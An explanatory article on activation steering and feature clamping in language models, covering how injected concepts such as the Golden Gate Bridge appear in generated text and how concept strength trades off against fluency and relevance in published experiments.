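# How language models fit an artificially injected concept into coherent text

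## What it means to inject a concept into a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Researchers can work out which pattern of internal numbers goes with a concept, such as a bridge, and add that pattern to the model's computation while it writes about something else. Bridges then tend to appear in the reply, even though nothing in the conversation mentions them. Adding a pattern in this way is called activation steering. When the pattern stands for a concept, we can also call it injecting the concept.

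If researchers inject the concept of a bridge while a model is writing about bread, the model may work the bridge into a sentence about bread, invent a reason for mentioning it, drop it and return to bread, or produce nonsense. Because the text doesn't support the injected concept, researchers can test whether the model writes about that concept or about what the text does support.

### How a model writes

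A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token of the text so far into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added.

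A layer does its work in two steps. Attention copies information from the streams of earlier tokens into the current one. Then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position by itself. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the update in a form that comes to this, with h for the stream at one token:

m = h + Attention(h and the streams of earlier tokens)

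next h = m + MLP(m)

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Attention now reads from the new token's stream just as it reads from the streams of the user's words, so even an odd word becomes context that the next word has to fit.

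Injection is possible because the residual stream is a sum, so later layers process an added vector as they would the output of another layer. Elhage and colleagues note that information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so the injected vector may not survive. They saw hints that some neurons and attention heads remove information by reading it from the stream and writing back its negative.

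Injecting a concept also assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations (the numbers it computes for each token), and that this direction is roughly the same in many different contexts. If the hypothesis were badly wrong, adding a "bridge" vector to the model's activations as it processes text about bread should produce noise. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) found that adding a wedding vector often made the model write about weddings, which they count as evidence for the hypothesis.

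### Adding a concept vector

The simplest injection is

h' = h + a·v

where h is the residual stream at a chosen layer and position, v is the concept vector, and a is the injection strength.

To get v, researchers run the model on contrasting prompts and subtract. Turner and colleagues needed only one pair, such as "Love" and "Hate". The version now in common use averages over many prompts:

v = (mean of h over prompts with the concept) − (mean of h over prompts without it)

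The choice of contrast matters. Turner and colleagues found that "Love" minus "Hate" worked on GPT-2-XL, but "Love" minus a blank prompt did not. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) notes that the two sets of prompts often also differ in length, syntax or answer format, so the subtraction captures those differences along with the concept. *Steering Awareness* (2025) uses the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracts the average over 152 neutral words.

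Here is an invented example with a stream of three numbers (GPT-2-XL has 1,600). Suppose the stream averages (3, 1, 2) on prompts about bridges and (1, 1, −1) on neutral ones. Then v = (2, 0, 3). If the stream at some token in a bread recipe is h = (1, 4, −2) and the strength is a = 2, the new stream is

h' = (1, 4, −2) + 2·(2, 0, 3) = (5, 4, 4)

The middle number, which is unrelated to bridges in this toy model, stays the same. The later layers process the altered vector as usual.

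When Turner and colleagues injected "Anger" minus "Calm" at a strength of 10, the added vector was nearly ten times as long as the stream it joined, and they estimate that about 90% of the result came from the injection. Size alone does not explain the effect, since a random vector of the same length shifted the output noticeably but left it about as coherent as normal text. Strengths are not comparable between papers, or even between concepts in one paper. *Steering Awareness*, for instance, leaves each vector at whatever length the subtraction gives, so the same strength *a* is a stronger injection for some concepts than for others.

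### Clamping a feature

Subtracting prompts requires someone to pick the concept first. A sparse autoencoder finds candidate directions without that. It is a small separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations x out of a few ingredients, called features, from a very long list:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Each d is a feature's fixed direction, each f(x) is how active that feature is at this token, and b is a constant. Training penalizes both errors in rebuilding the activations and total feature activity, so most features are zero most of the time. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a given token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. To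 learn what a feature represents, researchers look at the texts that activate it. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and Anthropic later built a public demonstration, Golden Gate Claude, around that feature.

A transcoder also uses sparse features, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so its features describe what the MLP computes rather than what the residual stream contains.

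Clamping means fixing a feature's activation at a chosen value c. Templeton and colleagues split the stream into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the leftover error, change the one feature in the reconstruction, and put the error back untouched. The feature used to contribute f(x)·d and now contributes c·d, so the net change is

x' = x + (c − f(x))·d

Take another invented example, with x = (1, 4, −2), d = (0, 0.6, 0.8), a current activation of f(x) = 2 and a target of c = 10. The model receives

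x' = (1, 4, −2) + 8·(0, 0.6, 0.8) = (1, 8.8, 4.4)

Clamping the feature to 10 adds only one unit of d at a token where the feature is already at 9, and subtracts two units where it is at 12. Plain addition would add the same amount of d in all of these cases.

In practice, clamping a feature far above its usual range is close to adding a constant. Templeton and colleagues measure c in multiples of the feature's highest activation on the autoencoder's training data, and typically try values between −10 and 10. An ordinary activation on that scale lies between 0 and 1, so clamping at c = 10 always adds between 9 and 10 units, whether or not the text is already about bridges.

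### Where the injection goes, and for how long

Templeton and colleagues clamp a feature's activation at every token position in both the prompt and the reply. Contrastive activation addition, a widely used method summarised in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), adds its vector at every token the model generates. Both methods therefore inject the concept again at each new token, whatever the previous words were.

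Other designs inject the concept at only some token positions. *Steering Awareness* injects only at the last token of the prompt. Turner and colleagues start at the first token of the prompt and cover as many positions as their contrast prompts have tokens. They report that changing the last position reliably broke the syntax, perhaps because attention then has no chance to integrate the addition. This probably doesn't hold in general, since Zhu and Zhu inject at that position in newer models and get usable text.

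*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) injects the concept only at a few prompt tokens, not in the reply. The injection still affects the reply because the model stores what attention needs from each prompt token and reuses it for every new word. With suitable training, these prompt-only vectors score higher than vectors applied to the whole sequence on AxBench, a benchmark that measures whether the text contains the concept, is fluent, and answers the request.

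Zhu and Zhu went further and stopped the injection after one or five tokens, starting at the end of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering throughout the response. It could even influence how a model formatted its final answer to a mathematics problem, after it had reasoned without any injection. They offer two explanations, which their experiments cannot distinguish. The injection may leave a lasting change in the model's internal state, or the first few words may shape the rest of the response, since a model that has begun with "Sorry" will normally go on to refuse.

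The same ambiguity applies to any long passage written under injection. If a bridge appears in the second sentence and again in the tenth, the later mention may result from the injected vector or from the earlier mention. To separate the two, an experiment would have to keep the earlier words and remove the altered activations, or keep the altered activations and remove the words.

### How injection differs from asking

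The ordinary way to make a language model mention a bridge in a recipe is to ask for one in the prompt. The words of the request stay in the context, so the model can attend to "bridge" and the instruction around it at every later step. An injection adds no tokens. It changes the vectors of tokens that are already there, so the context contains no mention of a bridge until the model writes one.

Turner and colleagues tested whether injecting "wedding" has the same effect as adding an extra word to the prompt. Using GPT-2-XL and sentences from web pages, they compared injecting the wedding vector with putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence. They measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text. The figures are ratios to the unmodified model's perplexity, so anything below 1 is an improvement.

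| Sentences | Injected vector | Word in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| About weddings | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Not about weddings | 0.994 | 1.132 |

The visible word and the injection helped the model about equally in predicting wedding text. On all other text, the visible word made prediction 13% worse, while the injection did no harm. In a second test, researchers subtracted the raw token vector for "Calm" from the one for "Anger", before any layer had processed either, and added the result at layer 20. The completions barely got angrier, whereas adding the difference recorded at layer 20 had a strong effect. The vector's effect therefore depends mostly on what the first twenty layers compute, which counts against the idea that an injection acts like an invisible word.

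Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared how instructions and injections change a model's activations. They took replies that a model had written under an instruction and measured how far the instruction had shifted the activations at each token. The shift was strong at some tokens and almost absent at others, whereas a constant injection shifts the activations equally at every token. At the layer where they added a constant vector, the activations were further from the prompted ones than with no injection, but by the later layers they were closer. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that the model partly corrects the unnatural shift between those layers. If so, some of the work of fitting the concept into the text happens before the model outputs any word.

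Two theoretical results seem to disagree about whether a prompt can put a model in the same state as an injection. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, changing one existing token's vector can give an attention head exactly the output it would have had from an added prompt token, because the change alters both how much attention the token draws and what it passes on. But Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that almost surely no prompt reproduces the internal states that steering creates. Prompts are countable while the space of internal states is continuous, so a shifted state has probability zero of matching one that a prompt produces.

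The results are compatible because Zhu and Zhu match one head at one layer with everything else held fixed, while Mishra and colleagues consider the whole residual stream. Their result rules out only an exact match. A prompt might still come very close, and two different states can produce the same word.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) puts prompts and injections on a common scale. On this view, a model has something like a degree of belief that a concept applies. Words in the context are evidence that moves this belief, and an injection shifts its starting point. Mishra and colleagues accept this as a useful abstraction but deny that prompts and injections work through the same internal mechanisms. The abstraction predicts that enough contrary text should outweigh an injection, and that a stronger injection should take more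 text to outweigh.

### What the injection competes with, and how the text can turn out

At each step the injected concept is up against the topic that the prompt set, the text already written, and formal demands such as grammar, rhyme or the language of the reply. All of them act on the same scores. Suppose, to invent a case, that a recipe has reached "Now knead the", and that "dough" scores 5 and "bridge" scores 1. Softmax makes the odds e⁴, or about 55 to 1 for "dough". An injection that raises "bridge" by 3 points still leaves "dough" ahead, at 2.7 to 1. One that raises it by 5 points reverses the odds. After "The finished loaf is shaped like a", where the recipe has no strong favourite, the weaker injection might already be enough. (Real injections pass through many layers first, so their effect on the scores is not a fixed number of points.)

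Suppose the concept of a bridge is injected while a model is writing about bread. At first, the existing text is all about bread. Once it mentions a bridge, the context supports bridges too, so the next mention needs a weaker injection. Formal requirements such as grammar and rhyme depend little on topic. "Bridge" fits a slot for a singular noun as well as "dough" does, but it doesn't fit a slot that needs a rhyme for "bread".

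The model can then reply in several ways. In the made-up examples below, the prompt is a question about how to bake bread, and the injected concept is a bridge.

| Outcome | Definition | Invented illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Accommodation | Injected content appears in text that stays grammatical and locally sensible | "Fold the dough into an arch, like a small bridge, and let it rest." |
| Rationalization | The model gives a reason or invents a fact that makes the content look justified | "Bakers call this the bridge method, after the mill beside the old crossing." |
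| Breakdown | The text becomes repetitive, garbled or unrelated to the prompt | "Knead the bridge the bridge of the bridge bridge the" |
| Recovery | The model returns to the prompt's topic while the injection is still active | "Walk to the middle of the bridge. Back to the bread: knead for ten minutes." |

A single reply can contain more than one of these. Rationalization usually includes accommodation, but the model also adds details that the vector probably did not supply. For example, a direction for "bridge" presumably contains no information about mills or the names of baking methods.

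Breakdown includes both gibberish and fluent text that does not address the prompt, such as an essay on suspension cables in reply to a question about bread. Bao and colleagues list ignoring the instruction as one of two common failures of steering. The other is that the concept never appears in the text, which is an injection without visible effect rather than a breakdown.

A model's return to its original topic counts as recovery only if the injection is still running. If a model returns to the topic of bread after a one-token injection of the kind Zhu and Zhu use, the injection's effect may have faded. If it returns while the bridge vector is still being added at every new token, something in the prompt, the earlier text or the model's own processing has outweighed the vector.

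## Published examples of text written under an injected concept

The early evidence that a model can fit an injected concept into fluent text consisted of examples that showed the model's usual continuation of a prompt next to the one it wrote under injection. The best-known examples come from GPT-2-XL in 2023 and Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024.

### Love, anger and weddings in GPT-2-XL

In *Activation Addition* (2023), the first version of their steering paper, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues gave GPT-2-XL the prompt "I hate you because". The model normally continued "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With "Love" minus "Hate" added to its activations, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Both continuations open with "you are", and the injected concept appears only after that, where almost any description would be grammatical. The steered continuation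 still gives a reason, as "because" requires, but it is a reason to love someone, even though the prompt says "hate".

The table gives five more examples. GPT-2-XL has 48 layers, so most of these injections enter near the middle. The last row uses the same vector as the first, at 25 times the strength.

| Vector | Layer | Strength | End of the prompt | Continuation under injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
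| "I talk about weddings constantly" minus "I do not talk about weddings constantly" | 20 | 4 | "I went up to my friend and said" | The speaker plans to "talk about the wedding in this episode of Wedding Season" |
| "Anger" minus "Calm" | 20 | 10 | "I think you're" | An obscene insult, then a story about a ban from Reddit |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" minus "The Eiffel Tower is in France" | 24 | 10 | "To see the eiffel tower, people flock to" | "the Vatican", followed by a sentence that sends people to New York for a giant bell |
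| "I NEVER talk about people getting hurt" minus "I talk about people getting hurt" | 15 | 4 | "and so sadly the rock" | "was never talked about" |
| The wedding vector again | 20 | 100 | "I went up to my friend and said" | "I don't know what i n the being of it" |

In the wedding example, the prompt calls for something a person says to a friend, and the injected concept becomes the topic of the speech. The model also invents a show called "Wedding Season", which gives the speaker a reason to bring up weddings. Neither contrast prompt mentions a show. Both mention weddings, so one might expect the subtraction to cancel the topic, and Turner and colleagues remark that the result is not trivial.

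The anger vector takes effect at the first noun, where the model completes "I think you're a" with an insult. By the second sentence, the model has given the insult a context by presenting it as the opening of an anecdote about someone Reddit banned for offensive remarks. Another sample with the same vector, layer and strength is less coherent. The model repeats the insult and drifts into "that's what I'm saying, and that's what I said", which is grammatical but adds nothing. Because the injection was identical in both samples, how well the anger fitted depended partly on chance in token sampling.

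The prompt about the Eiffel Tower ends with "people flock to", so a place should come next. The model wrote the Place de la Concorde without the injection and the Vatican with it. The contrast prompts name Rome but not the Vatican, so the model found a related place that suits a sentence about crowds of tourists. Its next sentence reuses the prompt's pattern ("To see" something, people go somewhere) for a bell in New York, which has nothing to do with Rome or the tower. The text then moves on to Rome's architecture and the dome of St. Peter's, and doesn't mention the tower again.

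The rock example reads badly in a different way. A rock is flying at a child who cannot dodge it, and the next verb should describe what the rock did. Under injection, the model instead writes that nobody ever talked about the rock, which is grammatical but doesn't fit the story. The model then changes the plot so that the silence makes sense, describing a painful secret that the narrator kept from nearly everyone.

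At a strength of 100, the wedding vector breaks the syntax. The output has a stray space inside "in" and a meaningless phrase, though a few words later the model produces a well-formed sentence, "This is my wedding". Turner and colleagues list this among their failures, along with a more ambitious attempt at layer 10 and a strength of 7. They built a vector from a sentence in which the speaker claims to follow the word "goose" with a special scream, and added it to a prompt about geese in New York's parks. The output contained no clear scream, only "heeee-oh", and was incoherent.

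GPT-2-XL also writes nonsense without an injected concept. Its ordinary continuation about the Eiffel Tower describes the tower as a gift from the United States and gives "Arc de Triomphe" as another name for it. An absurd sentence written under injection is therefore weak evidence that the injection caused the absurdity, unless it also contains the injected concept.

### The bridge and transit features in Claude 3 Sonnet

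Claude 3 Sonnet was a far more capable model, and Anthropic had trained it to answer users rather than just continue text. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues clamped its middle-layer Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum activation, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, when asked "what is your physical form?", Claude normally answers that it has none. With the feature clamped, it said it was "the iconic bridge itself", according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge*.

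Claude's usual answer rejects the question's assumption that Claude has a physical form. The answer under injection accepts the assumption and names the bridge as that form. This answer follows the wording of the question more closely, but it is false. The bridge fits easily because the question allows a large physical object as an answer, provided that the model leaves out what it would otherwise write about itself.

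The researchers also clamped a feature for transit infrastructure at 5 times its maximum, and the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have. The feature responds to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes as well as bridges, so clamping it did not obviously determine which of these the model would mention. The prompt may have favoured a bridge, or bridges may be central to what the feature represents, since the texts that activate it most strongly include one about a bridge that every train line has to cross and another about delays at bridges and tunnels.

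Both results also test the features' labels. Templeton and colleagues named each feature by reading texts in which it was active, then clamped it in contexts where it was inactive, and the output matched the name. (The same paper clamps features for code errors and for addition, with results that include an invented error message and a wrong product.)

These effects usually required setting the feature to values outside the range it reaches on real text. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because they change one feature at a time, whereas ordinary text activates several related features together. But when they set a feature to around 100 times its maximum on real text, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

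### Golden Gate Claude

Later the same week, Anthropic gave the public 24 hours of access to a version of the model with the bridge feature turned up. In its announcement, Anthropic stresses that it had neither given this model a hidden instruction to play a bridge nor trained it further to do so. The announcement describes replies to three requests. In *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison quotes parts of two more replies from his own conversations.

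| Request | What the reply keeps | Where the bridge goes |
|---|---|---|
| How to spend $10 | A recommendation for using the money | The thing to pay for: a drive across, with the toll |
| A love story | A lover, a beloved and longing | The beloved, with a car as the lover |
| What Claude imagines it looks like | A description of the speaker | The speaker's own appearance |
| Names for a pet pelican | An entry with a name and a reason for it | The name, and then the reason |
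| A recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels | Instructions, and warm chocolate | The thing to cover in chocolate |

The toll answer fits its question best of these examples. Someone who asks how to spend ten dollars needs a use for a small sum, and paying a bridge toll is one. The answer would be eccentric coming from a person, but it is grammatical, on topic and not wrong.

The love story took more invention, because readers would not easily recognise a bridge falling in love. The model kept to the requested genre by writing about a car that longs to reach the Golden Gate Bridge, and it set the story on a foggy day. It is impossible to tell from the reply whether the fog came from the injected direction or from the model's general knowledge of San Francisco, because fog is a natural detail to add to a story about the bridge.

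The pelican entry is harder for the model because the format includes an explanation as well as a name. "Golden Gate" works as a name for a pet, but the model wrote that it would suit the pelican, "with its striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables". Grammatically, the cables seem to belong to the bird. The reason fits the bridge and not the pelican, so this is a poor rationalization in the sense used in the previous section.

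The pretzel recipe goes furthest wrong while still looking like a recipe. Willison's extract tells the cook to wipe away any fog and then "pour the warm chocolate mixture over the bridge/brick combination", which must then air dry, after which pedestrians can still walk along it. The text uses imperative cooking verbs in a sensible order and still mentions chocolate, but this part of the instructions no longer mentions pretzels, and nobody could make the dish from it. The reply is hard to give a single label because each clause is well formed but the whole fails at its task.

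These replies suggest that the bridge fits best where the request leaves a choice open. Almost anything can be the beloved in a love story or the name of a pet. A recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels needs pretzels under the chocolate, and putting the bridge there produces nonsense. "Bridge" is not an alternative to words such as "pour" and "allow", which give a recipe its form, and that may be why the form survives in all five replies. Five replies are weak evidence for a general rule, though, and the people who published them chose which ones to show.

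The recipe mentions the bridge again in its last sentence, and both the earlier mention and the clamp, which was still active, made that more likely. The GPT-2-XL examples separate these two influences slightly better, because a wedding in the third sentence cannot come from a fresh injection.

### Whether the clamped feature still stands for the bridge

The label "Golden Gate Bridge" comes from the texts that activate the feature most strongly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes posted online after the paper appeared, objects to naming the feature after such a small minority of the texts that activate it. These texts make up under 10% of the cases in which the feature is active, according to the notes' estimate, made by eye from Anthropic's graph. Anthropic's own scoring rates the feature as irrelevant to the bridge on the median text where it is active.

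If the feature usually represents something broader, such as landmarks, the demonstrations may have injected a different concept from the one in the label. Setting the feature to 10 times its maximum in the data may also make later layers react to a state that never occurs when the model reads or writes about a bridge.

Templeton and colleagues tested how specific the Golden Gate Bridge feature is by having a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate roughly 1,000 of its activations from 0 (irrelevant to the text) to 3 (cleanly identifies it). Opus rated all the strong activations as highly consistent with the bridge. Weaker activations included text about other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. Templeton and colleagues suggest that activation strength may reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present, or how central an example of the concept the text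 is. The autoencoder may also have separated the concepts imperfectly, or the feature's label may be slightly wrong.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" also checks whether the Golden Gate Bridge feature activates on text about the bridge. The feature had the highest average activation of any feature on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge, in several languages. The paper acknowledges that it has no rigorous way to measure this more generally.

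A commenter on *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* adds that counting cases overweights weak activations, because removing them affects the model's predictions less than removing strong ones. The commenter would instead weight each case by its activation. As a hypothetical example, suppose a feature is active on 100 tokens, 90 of them unrelated to the bridge with an activation of 0.05 each and 10 about the bridge with an activation of 0.8 each. Only 10% of the cases concern the bridge, but they contribute 10 × 0.8 = 8 to the total activation, compared with 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 from the unrelated tokens, so the bridge accounts for 64% of the total.

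The reply seems adequate on the question of which concept the researchers injected. The feature becomes more specific to the bridge as its activation rises, and clamping pushes it in that direction. Even according to the notes, the feature corresponds to the bridge at very high levels of activation.

The ratings are much less help with the worry about unnatural states. Claude 3 Opus could rate only activations that real text had produced, which reach at most 1 on the scale used for clamping. The effect of setting the feature to 10 is known only from the model's behaviour when researchers did so. That behaviour was plainly about the bridge, but the exaggeration may also have shaped it. No ordinary passage would give the bridge feature ten times its top value at words like "I" and "the", without the usual increase in related features. Claude's claim to be the bridge might be a product of that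 unusual state, and a milder injection might have produced only a mention. The demonstrations are therefore good evidence that the model's grammar and sense of genre can withstand a very large disturbance, but poor evidence of how it handles the concept at ordinary strength.

### How researchers and users picked the examples

Turner and colleagues disclose how they selected their examples. For each vector, they generated three pairs of completions, with and without the injection, and printed the pair they found most compelling. They had tried various contrast prompts to find ones that worked. Of 12 vectors they thought showed a distinct ability, they left out one because its first three pairs were unimpressive. They then repeated the demonstrations with other random seeds and sampling settings, and report that the results held up.

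Picking the best of three completions can make a moderately reliable effect look dependable. If an injection gives a fluent, on-concept completion 40% of the time, the chance of at least one among three is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. At 70% reliability, it is about 97%. Readers can't tell from the printed example which rate produced it. For one wedding vector, Turner and colleagues found that more than 90% of 200 completions contained a wedding word when they injected it at the best layer, compared with about 2% without the injection. However, a wedding word can also appear in a bad sentence.

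Selection also affects Templeton and colleagues' comparison of clamping with the older method of subtracting activations. They took seven cases in which clamping a feature had worked and used the older method to build a vector for each from a few example texts. The vectors steered about as well as clamping in two cases and failed to steer usefully in the other five. Because the researchers had chosen cases where clamping succeeded, the older method could at best have matched it. They call for a more rigorous comparison.

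Anthropic reports that Golden Gate Claude's replies to "most queries" began to mention the Golden Gate Bridge, but it doesn't give the number of queries or rate how well the mentions fitted. Users also had more reason to share funny replies than dull ones or ones that never mentioned the bridge. The examples show that a model can fit even a strongly injected concept into fluent text, since one good sentence is enough to establish that. Measuring how often this happens would require a fixed set of prompts, several injection strengths, and a score for every reply.

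## How text changes as the injection is strengthened

Since 2025, several groups have made such measurements using the AxBench benchmark or variants of it. They find that a stronger injection puts more of the concept into the text, up to a point, but also makes the text less fluent and less relevant to the request.

### Scoring the concept, fluency and relevance separately

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, used one language model, the judge, to grade text that another model wrote under injection. The judge gives each text three marks from 0 to 2. For the concept mark, it receives the text and a description of the concept, and a minimal or awkward mention earns a 1. For relevance, it receives the text and the user's instruction, and considers only whether they share a topic. For fluency, it receives the text alone. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks:

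score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/fluency + 1/relevance)

The score is the harmonic mean of the marks for concept, fluency and relevance, so it is zero if any mark is zero. For example, a model that answers a question about bread with a fluent essay on suspension cables might get 2 for the concept, 2 for fluency and 0 for relevance. Its score would be 0, although the ordinary average of those marks is 1.33.

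Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* where the marks diverge. A user asked Qwen3-8B to calculate a total profit percentage from four quarterly figures, and the injected concept was accountability for one's actions. The table compares three ways of injecting it. Contrastive activation addition adds the difference between two averages. Linear-AcT shifts and rescales the activations to resemble those the model has on text about the concept. Contrastive covariance steering, which Xenos and colleagues introduce, adds a vector after filtering out directions that vary just as much for other concepts.

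| Method | The reply | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | Discusses the percentages and never mentions accountability | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Linear-AcT | Discusses personal choices and social structures, and ignores the profits | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Contrastive covariance steering | Says the percentages reflect "the accountability of each quarter's actions" | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

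The last reply is an accommodation, and arguably also a rationalization, because the model redefines a profit figure to include accountability.

The three marks measure whether the text contains the concept, stays near the topic and reads fluently. They don't measure whether the concept makes sense where it appears, so nonsense can still score well. Golden Gate Claude's recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels probably would, because it mentions the bridge, its sentences are grammatical, and it is about chocolate, like the request.

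Wu and colleagues found that, in Google's Gemma 2 models, prompting for a concept scored about 0.9, while injecting sparse autoencoder features scored about 0.2. Part of that gap came from how they chose and labelled the features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used a supervised procedure to select and label features, which then performed nearly as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small number of extra weights. A mislabelled feature can fit smoothly into the text and still score 0, because the judge scores the text for a different concept. The low scores from 2025 are therefore weak evidence that models fit injected features badly into text.

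### Which score falls first

As Wu and colleagues raised the strength, relevance fell steadily. The concept score rose, but for injections into earlier layers it later fell again. They note that this agrees with Anthropic's October 2024 evaluation of feature steering, in which researchers clamped features related to social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet. A moderate range of strengths changed the model's answers with little effect on its scores on multiple-choice exams. Beyond that range, the scores dropped.

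The largest recent set of scores comes from *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, October 2026), which tested three models that generate both text and images. The study steered each model along eight contrasts, such as sad to happy or clean to dirty. Each contrast had 20 prompts asking for a description of a day in the city that included a given subject. The study ran each prompt at ten strengths, with seven choices of layers and with vectors derived from either text or images, producing 22,400 texts per model. A judge compared each text with the unsteered version and picked, for example, the happier one. In a separate call, the same judge scored fluency from 0 to 2.

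When the concept was injected into the middle layers, it was most noticeable at about 0.4 of the strength range, where fluency was about three quarters of its unsteered level. At higher strengths, fluency collapsed and the judge recognised the concept less often, even though it had been told that broken or repetitive text could still show the concept.

The figure of 0.4 depends on the range of strengths that Zeng and colleagues chose. They set the range so that the one or two highest strengths would produce broken output, so a collapse had to appear somewhere. They also tested only five strengths in each direction, of which 0.4 is the second, so the true peak could lie some way to either side. Fluency had already begun to fall by the time the concept was most noticeable, and this order is more informative than the exact figure.

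Images stayed more coherent than text. At 0.6 of their own strength range, they kept about 90% of their coherence, and the concept rate was above 90% of its maximum. The ranges for text and images are different, so this doesn't show that images stay coherent under a larger injection than text does. Images may have done better because a change of mood can spread through a whole picture without distorting any object in it, while a sentence has to be grammatical at every word.

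Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, scored coherence and also relevance, which Zeng and colleagues did not score. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, formatting habits, and personas such as pirates and famous scientists. As they raised the strength from 1 to 20, the target behaviour grew stronger and then weaker, while coherence and relevance fell throughout, approaching zero at the highest strengths.

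| Score out of 100 | Steered | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 49.3 | About 88 |
| Relevance | 44.0 | 78.6 and 82.4, in two models |

Steered text had 56% of the coherence of prompted text and between 53% and 56% of its relevance, so neither clearly failed first. These figures are averages over all trials, which presumably include strengths that nobody would choose in practice. Someone who picked a good strength for each behaviour should get better text than these averages suggest.

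Human ratings weakly suggest that relevance fails first. Xenos and colleagues asked people to rate replies at each method's best settings. With contrastive covariance steering, the replies were less fluent than unsteered ones for 33% of instructions and less relevant for 41%, a difference of only about five instructions because the test used fewer than 60. Together with the steady fall in relevance on AxBench, these ratings suggest that text usually drifts off topic before or as it becomes hard to read. In most of these tests, the concept is still present after both relevance and fluency have failed.

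The effect also depends on the kind of concept. In Bas and Novak's tests, steering towards a personality trait scored 90.8 for the trait, while prompting the same model scored 87.9. For famous people such as Marie Curie, steering scored only 51.4, compared with 89.1 for prompting, and quality declined early. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can change how a model writes but can't supply biographical facts. This is plausible because almost any sentence can be made more cheerful, but a sentence about Curie needs particular facts in particular places.

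### A toy model of the trade-off

A simple invented model shows how the same injection can respect grammar at one strength and break it at another. Suppose the injection adds a fixed amount s to the score of a single word, "bridge", at every position in a bread recipe. The unit is the nat, and adding one nat multiplies the word's odds by e, or about 2.7. If the word's probability was p, it becomes

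p′ = p·eˢ / (1 − p + p·eˢ)

After "shape the dough into a", the word "bridge" is grammatical but unlikely, with a probability of, say, 0.001. After "leave it for ten", grammar rules it out almost completely, so we can set its probability at 0.0000001. The last column of the table gives the chance that "bridge" appears at least once in 100 positions like the second, which is 1 − (1 − p′)¹⁰⁰.

| Push | Probability where "bridge" fits | Probability where grammar forbids it | Chance of a misplaced "bridge" in 100 tokens |
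|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.0000001 | 0.001% |
| 4 nats | 0.05 | 0.000005 | 0.05% |
| 8 nats | 0.75 | 0.0003 | 3% |
| 10 nats | 0.96 | 0.002 | 20% |
| 12 nats | 0.99 | 0.016 | 80% |

With a push of 4 nats, "bridge" fills about one suitable slot in twenty and almost never appears anywhere else. This accommodation needs no special mechanism for protecting grammar. The push is equally strong everywhere, but "bridge" starts from a far lower probability in slots where it would be ungrammatical.

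At 8 nats, "bridge" fills three quarters of the suitable slots. The recipe might read "Put the bridge in a bowl and cover the bridge with a bridge", which is grammatical but useless as a recipe. In the toy model, the text loses relevance before it becomes ungrammatical. Going from 10 to 12 nats barely increases how often "bridge" appears, because it already fills nearly every suitable slot, but it quadruples the risk of a misplaced word. This resembles the collapse in fluency that Zeng and colleagues measured just past the concept's peak.

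A longer reply is also more likely to contain a misplaced word at the same strength. With a push of 10 nats, a one-word answer has a 0.2% chance of being a misplaced "bridge", while a reply of 500 such positions has a 67% chance of containing one. This may help to explain a result in Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026). *Steering at the Source* steered two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters towards six personas, such as "evil" and "humorous". For every persona but one, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, changed by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths where the models' longer replies had fallen apart. Choosing an option gives errors little room to accumulate. If that is the reason, the range that Anthropic found in 2024 with multiple-choice exams may be too wide for long passages.

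The toy model is wrong in three ways. Later layers process the injection nonlinearly, so they may amplify the concept in one sentence and partly cancel it in another. A real injection also changes the scores of many words at once, including those needed to keep a sentence coherent. Finally, the toy model draws each token independently, but a real model's earlier tokens influence its later ones. One stray "bridge" can therefore lead to more, although at intermediate strengths some models correct themselves instead.

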